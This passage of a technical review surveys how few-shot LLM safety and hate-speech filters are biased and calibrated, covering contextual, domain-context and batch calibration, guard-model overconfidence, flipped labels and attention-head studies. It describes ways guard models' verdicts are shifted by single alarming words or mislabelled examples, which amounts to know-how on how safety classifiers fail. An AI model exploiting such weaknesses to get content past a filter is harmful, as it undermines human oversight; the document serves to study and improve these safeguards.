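P̄(y | C) = (1/M) Σ P(y | random string, C)

q(y) = P(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C)

The filter picks the label with the larger q. The experiments used 20 strings, each as long as an average text, and 50 unlabelled texts supplied enough words.

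Take a tweet to which the model gives a 0.90 probability of being hateful. With the averages from the scrambled tweets, the corrected scores are

hate: 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95

neutral: 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.00

and the verdict changes to "neutral". The tweet looked hateful, but less so than a random jumble of words from the same collection. If "N/A" had scored 0.50 for each label, contextual calibration would have left the verdict at "hate".

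"N/A" can also introduce bias. On three sets of reviews, calibrating with it made GPT-J's predictions slightly too positive, and a longer string of "N/A" increased the bias. Calibrating with random English words did not have this effect.

The table gives the average macro-F1 on the three sets of tweets.

| Model and correction | No examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
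| GPT-J, contextual | 30.9 | 48.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-J, domain-context | 65.9 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3, contextual | 36.2 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3, domain-context | 61.4 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

Domain-context calibration gave the best score in every column and removed most of the loss from adding examples. Going from zero to eight examples lowered GPT-J's score by 5.2 points without this correction and by 1.7 with it, while GPT-3's score fell by 4.1 points without it and rose by 0.4 with it. Most of the loss therefore looks like a threshold shift. The examples taught the models little, since even sixteen improved GPT-3's corrected score by less than two points.

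The vocabulary may account for only part of that shift. The random strings come after the same in-context examples as the real tweets, so domain-context calibration also removes majority-label and recency bias. But after calibration with random English words, GPT-J still labelled most of the hateful-tweet collection "hate", however many words the strings contained. Only calibration with words from the tweets brought its answers closer to an even split.

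A one-sentence instruction defining the two labels noticeably helped GPT-3 only when combined with the correction. With eight examples, the instruction raised the uncorrected score from 47.4 to 47.7 and the corrected score from 61.8 to 68.6. For text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, it raised the uncorrected score from 58.5 to 64.1 but lowered the corrected score from 71.9 to 68.1.

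Another way to avoid the bias is to choose label words unrelated to hate. When the labels were "favor" and "against", or "X" and "Y", the tweets' vocabulary no longer biased GPT-J toward one of them, and its uncorrected scores improved. After domain-context calibration, however, "neutral" and "hate" did best, as descriptive labels had in Wu and colleagues' short prompts.

Domain-context calibration has two weaknesses in a safety filter. First, a string of random words from hateful tweets may contain slurs. Under a policy that bans slurs, "unsafe" is the right answer for that string, but the method would count it as bias. Second, the method subtracts the same amount from every text's score, which makes sense for a collection on one subject. Random words from a whole social network would mostly concern food, sport and work, so the model might show no lean towards "unsafe" on them, and the filter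 would keep flagging harmless posts about immigration. A developer could estimate the lean separately for each subject, but Fei and colleagues did not test that.

### Calibrating on real texts

Batch calibration uses no artificial inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's probabilities over M real, unlabelled texts and divide by that average:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) Σ P(y | xᵢ, C)

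The filter has to score these texts anyway, so the correction needs no extra calls to the model. About ten texts were enough for good results, and a running average can refine the estimate as more texts arrive.

Zhou and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on 13 tasks with one example per class. Batch calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small version and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. For the small version, contextual calibration lowered accuracy to 62.4% and domain-context calibration to 65.0%.

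Those two corrections did badly on tasks that compare two texts. On one that asks whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration cut the small model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that "N/A" paired with "N/A" looks like a match, so the supposedly neutral input favours one label. Random words may also form accidental links with each other or with the examples. None of the 13 tasks concerned harm, but a filter that judges a chatbot's reply to a user's message also reads a pair of texts.

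An uneven mix of harmful and harmless texts can shift batch calibration's cut-off up or down. Suppose that the log-odds of "unsafe" form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 for harmful texts and −2 for harmless ones, and that a filter uses the batch's average as its cut-off. If half the batch is harmful, the cut-off is zero, and the filter catches 98% of the harmful texts and flags 2% of the harmless ones. If only 10% is harmful, the cut-off falls to −1.6 and the filter flags 34% of the harmless texts. If 90% is harmful, the cut-off rises to 1.6 and the filter misses 34% of the harmful texts.

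Zhou and colleagues also describe a version with adjustable strength, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction. Choosing the strength with labelled data raised the small model's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. When there are only two possible labels, choosing the strength amounts to setting the cut-off directly.

Guo and Yuan show that all these methods choose a label when its log-odds exceed a reference value. The methods differ in where that value comes from.

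| Correction | Source of the reference value | Main risk in a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | "N/A" or a blank | The input really is safe |
| Domain-context | random words from the texts | The words may really be unsafe |
| Batch | real texts, unlabelled | The share of harmful texts moves the average |

Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to locate a bias. They do not recommend it for deployment, because it needs access to the test batch.

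### Bias that remains after correction

A correction can raise a model's score and still leave it much better at one class than another. To measure this remaining bias, Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 tasks. They used two measures. The first compares the model's average label probabilities with an even split. The second, the relative standard deviation, divides the standard deviation of accuracy across classes by overall accuracy. For example, if a filter judges equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts and is right on 84% of the unsafe ones and 36% of the safe ones, its relative standard deviation is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4.

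All the Llama 2 models scored 0.6 or more on this second measure with two examples or none. With eight examples, the scores fell to about 0.4, and adding more made little difference. So examples usually reduced label bias in these general tasks but left a good deal of it.

The choice of examples greatly affected both performance and bias. For each task, Reif and Schwartz gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 five different sets of eight examples. The best set for each task gave an average F1 of 0.57 and a relative standard deviation, their measure of bias, of 0.38, compared with 0.36 and 1.08 for the worst. The correlation between F1 and bias was −0.74, so sets that gave lower F1 also tended to make the model favour some classes over others.

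Contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it made instruction-tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration worked well with few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that instruction-tuned models have rarely seen inputs like "N/A" or scrambled words in training, so their responses to such inputs are a poor guide to how they treat real texts.

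The paper's own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the examples already in the prompt. It removes one example, asks the model to classify it using the others, and repeats this for each example. It then averages the probabilities within each class and uses the mean of those class averages as the reference value. This value does not depend on how many examples each class has, which avoids batch calibration's main weakness. With eight or sixteen examples, the method beat contextual and domain-context calibration on accuracy and on both measures of bias, although considerable differences between classes remained. A safety filter might benefit less if its examples are clear-cut cases written by hand, because they would not show how the model treats ambiguous posts.

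Newer models seem to need these corrections less. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compared the corrections on ten sets of general questions, with two examples in the prompt. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −14.0 to +11.8 | −0.7 to +26.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | −1.7 to +4.4 | −0.7 to +5.2 |

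Their own correction takes the average from 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers from each class. It rarely worked outside the setting they had calculated it for. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. That happened in 10% of transfers to another model, 10% to another prompt format and 22% to another dataset. A developer who rewrites the policy or changes the examples should therefore expect to measure the bias again.

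Long label names also make calibration less effective. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B, domain-context and batch calibration generally outperformed contextual calibration but worked less well when labels had several tokens. Many harm categories have names that long, such as "incitement to violence".

### Biased and overconfident guard models

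A filter can be overconfident without favouring either label. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in every verdict but is right only 80% of the time, and its mistakes fall equally on safe and unsafe texts. Confidence calibration would lower the stated 99% to 80% without changing any verdict, and there would be no bias for bias calibration to correct. With hateful tweets, GPT-J did favour one label. Most of its verdicts were "hate", and lowering its confidence would not have changed them.

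Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 benchmarks, mainly for overconfidence. They grouped verdicts by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for judging users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging chatbots' responses (MD-Judge). The highest were about 28% on both tasks. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

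Liu and colleagues then tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration with a blank space, and batch calibration. The table shows each model's average calibration error on prompts, in percent, and the probability of "safe" it gave to a blank prompt.

| Guard model | "Safe" for a blank | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
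| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Contextual calibration had the lowest error for four of the six models, but it made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction lowered the cut-off for an "unsafe" verdict to a probability of 0.5%. On HarmBench, where every request is harmful, this cut the error from 6.3% to 0.1%. On XSTest, which includes many harmless requests, it raised the error from 5.0% to 25.5%.

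Similarly, Llama Guard 2's average error fell partly because some of the benchmarks contain only harmful requests. Its error fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench but rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation set, where most texts are harmless. On a stream of mostly harmless messages, the same correction could cause more errors than it prevents.

Batch calibration raised the average error of all six models on prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks' uneven shares of harmful texts distorted its estimate of the models' bias. WildGuard's error on HarmBench rose from 6.3% to 30.6%, which fits this explanation. When every text is harmful, subtracting the average makes the less blatant ones look safe.

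When the models judged responses, temperature scaling worked best for six of the nine, while contextual calibration increased the error for seven. As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a blank input was a poor reference when the model had to read two texts together. Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts, so it improved only how well the models' confidence was calibrated.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the blank prompt with the single word "unsafe". Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, and Aegis Permissive's from 53.1% to 16.5%, which reversed both verdicts. Llama Guard 3's probability fell from 90.5% to 53.1%, and WildGuard's only from 99.5% to 92.0%. One word with no context could change a guard model's verdict. However, "unsafe" is also a label word for some of these models, so they may have been repeating it rather than reacting to harmful vocabulary in general.

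### Harmful words in harmless texts

Newer guard models still react strongly to individual phrases. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, showed prompts to these models a few words at a time. The probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. Moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict.

The tests also included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard judged 77.0% of them correctly, the largest Qwen3Guard 80.2%, Llama Guard 4 93.2% and the smallest Granite Guardian 27.9%. The largest ShieldGemma reached 98.0%, but it missed so much harmful content that its average F1 on six other benchmarks was only 35.7, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard.

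A badly placed cut-off is still part of the problem. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to chatbots, the largest Qwen3Guard ranked harmful messages above harmless ones better than Lek and colleagues' model did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 89.8 against 84.5. But at the usual cut-off of 0.5, its F1 was lower, at 68.9 against 77.6. Qwen3Guard was also less well calibrated, with an average error of 13.8% against 8.8%.

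LLaDA-Guard, a model by Lek and colleagues, compares how probable the text is if it is unsafe with how probable it is if it is safe. Every word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase should count for less. The model judged 87.9% of the dangerous-sounding questions correctly, better than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard but worse than Llama Guard 4. Unlike the calibration methods, this approach requires fine-tuning, for which they used 40,000 labelled texts.

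Changing the cut-off cannot help if the same word is harmful in one post and friendly in another. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Annotators from those groups judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and labelled about 59% as reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but it was designed for chatbot requests, not social media posts. Across eight current systems and the older Perspective API, agreement with the annotators ranged from slightly below chance to a Cohen's kappa of 0.30.

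Chance and Chang then added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the average probability it assigned to a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general shift that also makes the model more likely to miss real abuse. Because the probability fell more for reclaimed uses, the model may also have become slightly better at telling the two apart, but averages alone cannot show whether it did. Definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse.

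Whole topics can bias a verdict, as single words can. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) compared models' false alarms with the topics the models associate with toxicity. The link was strongest for politics, and GPT-4 Turbo had sharper stereotypes than less advanced models. A list of sensitive words would therefore miss some of the texts that a filter is likely to misjudge.

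### Models that hide their probabilities

Fei and colleagues' results on harmful tweets come from models released between 2020 and 2022. The newer tests show that guard models still overreact to vocabulary, but they mostly used prompts without examples, so they do not show whether examples make the problem worse in current models. They also do not show how well domain-context calibration would work on today's largest models.

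All the corrections discussed here need the probabilities of the label words, which many hosted models do not provide. Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UniGuard*, 2026) measured the F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on safety benchmarks but could not measure their calibration error, because the companies' interfaces gave no token probabilities. Every public guard model they tested had a calibration error above 30% on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as a log of an AI agent's actions or a new policy.

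Even when the label probabilities are available, this bias is harder to correct in reasoning models. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1, where subtracting a constant rarely changes the verdict. The vocabulary bias that GPT-J showed amounts to 2.9 in log-odds. Subtracting that amount reverses a verdict with a probability of 0.90, but it lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.98. If the model's reasoning has already taken an alarming word as proof of harm, correcting the probabilities afterward is unlikely to change the verdict.

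The random-word test needs only the model's verdicts, so a developer can run it on a hosted model. The developer sends the model a hundred scrambled strings of words from the texts it will judge and another hundred of words from general English, then compares how often it answers "unsafe" for each set. A large difference would show that the vocabulary affects the verdict, although some of the strings may contain words that the policy forbids.

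## What models take from examples and what they keep from training

GPT-J learned to associate certain words with hate during training, and labelled examples in the prompt did not undo that association. An example could teach a model the rule that connects texts to labels, or it could teach only which labels exist and what an answer looks like. In the second case, the model would still apply the idea of harm it already had.

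### Examples with random labels

To separate these possibilities, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. The study used six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, including hate speech data. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Labels that were always wrong lowered GPT-J's classification score by nearly 10 points, but the model still scored higher than it did without examples.

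Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers kept the labels but replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model chose between labels in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. The model then applies a rule it learned in training.

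Some of these models had little accuracy to lose, because they barely beat guessing on many of the datasets even with correct labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) made this objection in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, and added that wrong labels do more harm in longer prompts and larger models. They gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Wherever correct labels beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. On posts from a white supremacist forum, random labels reduced the probability that the largest Llama 2 gave the right label by about 29% (geometric mean).

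This damage often didn't show up in accuracy. When a model's confidence in the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its verdict stays the same, but its confidence is closer to the cut-off.

Kossen and colleagues also tested a rule that could not have been in any model's training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, so models can learn a new rule from examples.

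### Examples with flipped labels

Consistently flipped labels, unlike random ones, give a model a rule to follow. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels on six tasks, including ETHOS, a collection of online comments labelled for hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per class with all the labels swapped, so hateful comments were labelled harmless and harmless ones hateful. The answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that fully followed the examples would score close to zero.

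The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correctly labeled examples to 22.5% with flipped labels. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, fell only to about chance. Instruction tuning had made the model less likely to follow labels that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words.

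Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models also learned flipped labels to some extent, and that large models never learned them fully. Both findings contradict Wei and colleagues, who concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training. The large models' predictions stayed less certain with flipped labels than with normal ones, and adding examples eventually stopped helping. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. They learned the neutral labels "A" and "B" equally easily in either direction, so the difficulty with flipped labels came from what the label words mean.

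Newer studies also found that models can learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models in its comparison learned swapped labels, such as "non-hate" for "hate". In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), however, a model needed many more examples to flip the labels of financial news than to adopt a persona.

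*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) has the most detailed numbers on hate speech. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
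| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On duplicate questions, even examples with flipped labels were far better than none, which fits the idea that examples teach the task and the format. On hate speech, correctly labeled examples changed about 15% of the verdicts but barely changed accuracy. The model was right both with and without examples on 58.9% of the comments, so the examples must have corrected about 8% of the verdicts and spoiled nearly as many.

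With flipped labels, the model did not consistently follow either the examples or its training, and it performed close to chance. Krishna Kumar also reports that no answer was both correct and in line with the flipped labels, but this is true by definition because a flipped label is always wrong.

### A prior over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a theory that could explain both why random labels do so little harm and why flipped labels are hard to learn. To predict the next word, a language model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. In a few-shot prompt, it has to work out the task. If θ is a possible task, S the examples and x the text to be judged, the probability of label y is

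P(y | S, x) = Σ P(y | S, x, θ) P(θ | S, x)

The sum includes every task to which the model assigns some probability. It weights each task's answer by how probable the task is given the prompt. Training sets the starting probabilities, called the prior, and the examples update them.

Suppose that there are only two possible tasks. Task A is to apply the usual idea of harm, by which any slur is unsafe. Task B is to apply a policy that permits slurs reclaimed by the targeted group. By Bayes' rule,

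P(B | S) / P(A | S) = P(B) / P(A) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where r is how many times more probable an example is under B than under A. In the table, which uses invented numbers, every example is a reclaimed slur labelled "safe", with an r of 4.

| Prior probability of B | After 2 examples | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 87% |

Four examples are enough to reverse a model's weak preference for A, but they have almost no effect on a strong one. An open threat labelled "unsafe" fits both tasks equally well, so its r is 1. A developer could add dozens of such examples without giving the model any information about how to treat reclaimed slurs.

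On this view, random labels do little harm because the texts and label words already point to a familiar task. Flipped labels point to a task that was rare in training, so the model needs much more evidence before it performs that task.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind makes the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows, provided that the examples carry enough information about the task to outweigh the confusion from joining unrelated examples, which rarely appear together in ordinary documents. They then trained small models on artificial text. More and longer examples improved accuracy, but the models could not learn tasks absent from their training text.

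In one setting that Xie and colleagues tested, a model was less accurate with a few correct examples than with none, and its accuracy recovered as they added more. They suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure interfered with the model's predictions at first. Correct, balanced examples might lower a safety filter's accuracy in the same way, just by making the prompt look less like the text it was trained on. This is only a possibility, because the evidence comes from an artificial language.

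Real models depart from the theory in several ways. The order of independent examples should not affect an ideal Bayesian learner. But when Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the reverse, the models' predictions favoured whichever rule came last. This differs from ordinary recency bias, which favours the latest label. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites further evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian learner's present forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later.

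Liu also objects that the models kept answering with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex" after seeing them as labels, whereas a Bayesian learner should have treated the varied nonsense as uninformative and answered "dog". But a Bayesian learner would also have answered with nonsense if it inferred that the task was to reuse the words in the label position. With a suitable prior, the theory can explain most results after the fact, so it is hard to refute and of limited use for predicting what a new set of examples will do.

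### From the examples to the answer

Studies of language models' internals show more directly how labels in the prompt affect the answer. A model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. At the last "Label:", the model can use the demonstrations only through these heads.

Label words first collect information from the examples before them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on classifying sentiment, emotions, news topics and question types. They blocked information flowing from the example texts to the label words that followed. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but doing it in the last five, or isolating randomly chosen words instead, had little effect. So by the middle layers, the word "unsafe" after a demonstration probably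 holds a summary of the text before it as well as its own meaning.

In later layers, the model reads this information from the label words. It usually chose the label that received more attention from the end of the prompt (AUC of nearly 0.8). Wang, Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL tended to confuse classes whose label words had similar internal representations. Training a small set of weights to adjust the attention on each label word raised average accuracy by 16.7%.

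Some of the heads that do this reading are induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. At the final colon, they attend to the labels after the earlier colons. This copying could explain why some models repeat the label of a single example.

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separated attention heads that recognise the set of possible labels from heads that favour the correct one. They tested Llama 3 8B with eight examples on seven datasets, none about harm. Disabling the top 3% of label-set heads cut the share of answers that used a listed label from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the same share of correct-label heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers still used a listed label.

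Induction heads overlapped mainly with the label-set heads, so copying seems to help a model give a valid label more than it helps the model choose the correct one. When Yang and colleagues added the output of the label-set heads from few-shot prompts to the model's processing of zero-shot prompts, accuracy rose to the few-shot level. Much of what examples contributed in these tasks was therefore knowledge of the possible answers, as Min and colleagues had concluded from models' behavior alone. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot accuracy mainly to another group, function-vector heads, which lie slightly deeper in the model than induction heads.

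### How wrong examples spoil an answer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how wrong labels affect a model's answer at each layer. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples from 14 datasets, two of them on hate speech, with either correct or consistently wrong labels. They then read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped at each layer.

Up to a certain layer, correct and wrong examples led to similar accuracy. In later layers, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged at layer 13 or 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the full models and for the same models with their late layers switched off.

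| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Switching off the late layers helped GPT-J much more than the other two models. Most of its improvement came from the attention heads, since switching off only the late heads raised accuracy to 47.6%. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that looked up earlier texts of the same class and copied their wrong labels. Removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples.

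Removing the five heads worked less well for the most realistic kind of error, a prompt in which some labels are wrong. With half of the labels wrong, it closed only 15% of the average gap, and on ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, it widened the gap by 5%.

A general lean towards one label can't fully explain these losses. For two-way tasks, Halawi and colleagues removed that lean by setting the cut-off at the median score for each dataset. Accuracy still fell, so the wrong labels must have made the models worse at telling the classes apart.

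Accuracy sometimes fell in the late layers even when the examples were correct. All the models were more accurate on most of the datasets when stopped at the layer where the two conditions split. This late drop may explain why correct examples can hurt, but the results do not show that the examples caused it.

Liu found a similar pattern with one-sided labels. When every example had the label "cat", the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B still favoured "dog" for nearly all descriptions of dogs, but the last layers reversed this completely. The test included only dogs, so a middle layer that always favoured "dog" would have scored just as well. An experiment on Pythia-1B is more convincing. When Liu replaced the attention output of three layers with the output from a prompt with balanced labels, the probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the same as with the balanced prompt itself.

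### Safety judges with a different policy

Most of these experiments used labels whose meaning is hardly in dispute. Harm is a harder case, because developers train current models at length to recognise and refuse it, and a moderation policy may define it differently. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three guard models adapt to such differences. The study varied explanations and policies, not labelled demonstrations, so it offers only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts.

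One experiment added explanations of unfamiliar terms. Correct explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06 on 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024. Explanations did not consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the models already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations hardly lowered F1 on either set of prompts. The models changed their verdicts more often on texts with rare words, which they had presumably learned less about in training.

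A second experiment changed the policy. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. A stricter version banned every mention of a sensitive subject, even a request for help. To comply, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but they changed about 5%. Removing the original policy had made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the models had been applying their own standard of harm all along.

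The models could follow an unusual policy when it did not involve their own idea of harm. When told that only texts about ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified texts about sports correctly. But when the texts were truly harmful and unrelated to sport, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong, and two of the guard models also did badly.

The most effective change Alloula and colleagues made was to call the classes 1 and 2 instead of safe and unsafe, while keeping the same definitions. Compliance with the altered policies more than doubled but remained incomplete. In Bayesian terms, the models had a strong prior about what "unsafe" means and almost none about what "2" means.

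This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that "benign" and "illicit" worked better than digits in short prompts, but in their task the words' ordinary meanings matched the correct labels and so helped the model. With an altered policy, those meanings get in the way. Alloula and colleagues also defined each number in the prompt, so the models did not have to work out its meaning from examples, which is harder, at least for older models. When Wei and colleagues replaced the ETHOS labels with "foo" and "bar", two OpenAI models did no better than chance, while a more capable one exceeded 80%.

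### Ignored examples and copied mistakes

Demonstrations can therefore fail in two opposite ways. First, they may have no effect if they contradict what the model learned about harm in training. A support forum might label frank accounts of self-harm "safe" and find that the filter still flags them, because four or eight examples are too few to outweigh that training.

The model may also follow examples it should have ignored. With 40 examples, half of them mislabelled, GPT-J's accuracy was 12 points lower than with correct labels. Borderline examples carry a similar risk even when nobody has made a mistake. A "safe" label on a veiled threat could mean that the policy allows jokes, that it allows vague threats, or that one annotator read the remark generously. If the model infers that vague threats are allowed, it may pass texts the developer wanted to catch. None of these experiments tested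 borderline examples of harm separately, so how often this happens is unknown.

A model that resists flipped labels, as Flan-PaLM did, is less likely to copy an annotator's mistakes but also less likely to adopt an unusual policy. Alloula and colleagues warn that models that adapt more easily are also more vulnerable to wrong information in the prompt.

A developer can check which failure is more likely by swapping the safe and unsafe texts in the demonstrations while leaving the labels in place. This makes every label wrong but keeps the labels' proportion and order the same. If the verdicts on a few hundred test texts hardly change, the model is learning little from how texts and labels are paired, and it is better to change the policy or the label words. If many verdicts change, the model is learning from the pairing, and a single mislabelled demonstration could affect its verdicts.

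## How the number, length and format of examples change the result

Too many examples in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, even if all of them are correct. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. Researchers look for it by adding examples a few at a time and plotting the score at each step as a shot-count curve. Some curves rise and then fall, some keep rising, and others fall from the first example.

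### Scores that peak and then decline

Tang and colleagues had seven models classify sentences from software specifications as functional requirements (things the program must do) or non-functional ones (qualities such as speed or security). The prompts had between 0 and 160 examples, which the researchers chose at random, by similarity of meaning, or by TF-IDF. TF-IDF rates two texts as similar if they share words that are rare in the rest of the collection. The researchers took examples from each class in turn so that those from common classes would not outnumber those from rare ones.

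TF-IDF gave the best results for every model except Llama 3.2 3B. On PURE, the larger of the two collections, most models did best with about 5 to 20 examples. With more examples, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B gradually declined, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off. Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On the smaller collection, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.95 with 10 to 20 examples, one point above the best fine-tuned model in the comparison.

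Llama 3.2 3B's failure looks partly like a bias towards the label "functional". With more than 20 examples, it either labelled every requirement functional or seemed to label them at random. Even at its best, it correctly labelled 98% of the functional requirements in the smaller collection but only 24% of the non-functional ones.

The declines were steeper when the models had to choose among 12 classes. Both Llama models and Gemma got much worse, although DeepSeek-V3 still improved as the number of examples rose from 120 to 160. Tang and colleagues then relabelled the texts under a newer standard with nine classes, and every model peaked with fewer examples. They suggest that the new classes were closer to what the models had learned in training. But it also takes fewer examples to show nine classes than 12, which could explain the earlier peaks too.

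The number of examples may not have caused the decline in these curves. TF-IDF picks the most similar examples first, so each added example is less relevant than the last. The hundredth may hurt because it matches the text poorly. If so, a larger pool of labelled texts would contain more close matches and allow longer prompts.

Recognising lies is closer to safety work than sorting software requirements is. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,600 hotel reviews and on transcripts of 121 courtroom clips and 320 recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked. About half the items in each collection were deceptive, and each prompt had 2 to 10 examples. GPT-4o's F1 rose at first with more examples, then fell. Gemma 2 eventually got worse on the courtroom clips and the descriptions but kept improving on the reviews.

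The later fall does not seem to have wiped out the gain. The table gives F1 without examples and with randomly chosen ones.

| Model | Courtroom clips | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.6 → 71.4 | 44.0 → 46.9 | 53.7 → 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.0 → 68.1 | 48.5 → 51.2 | 52.3 → 59.2 |
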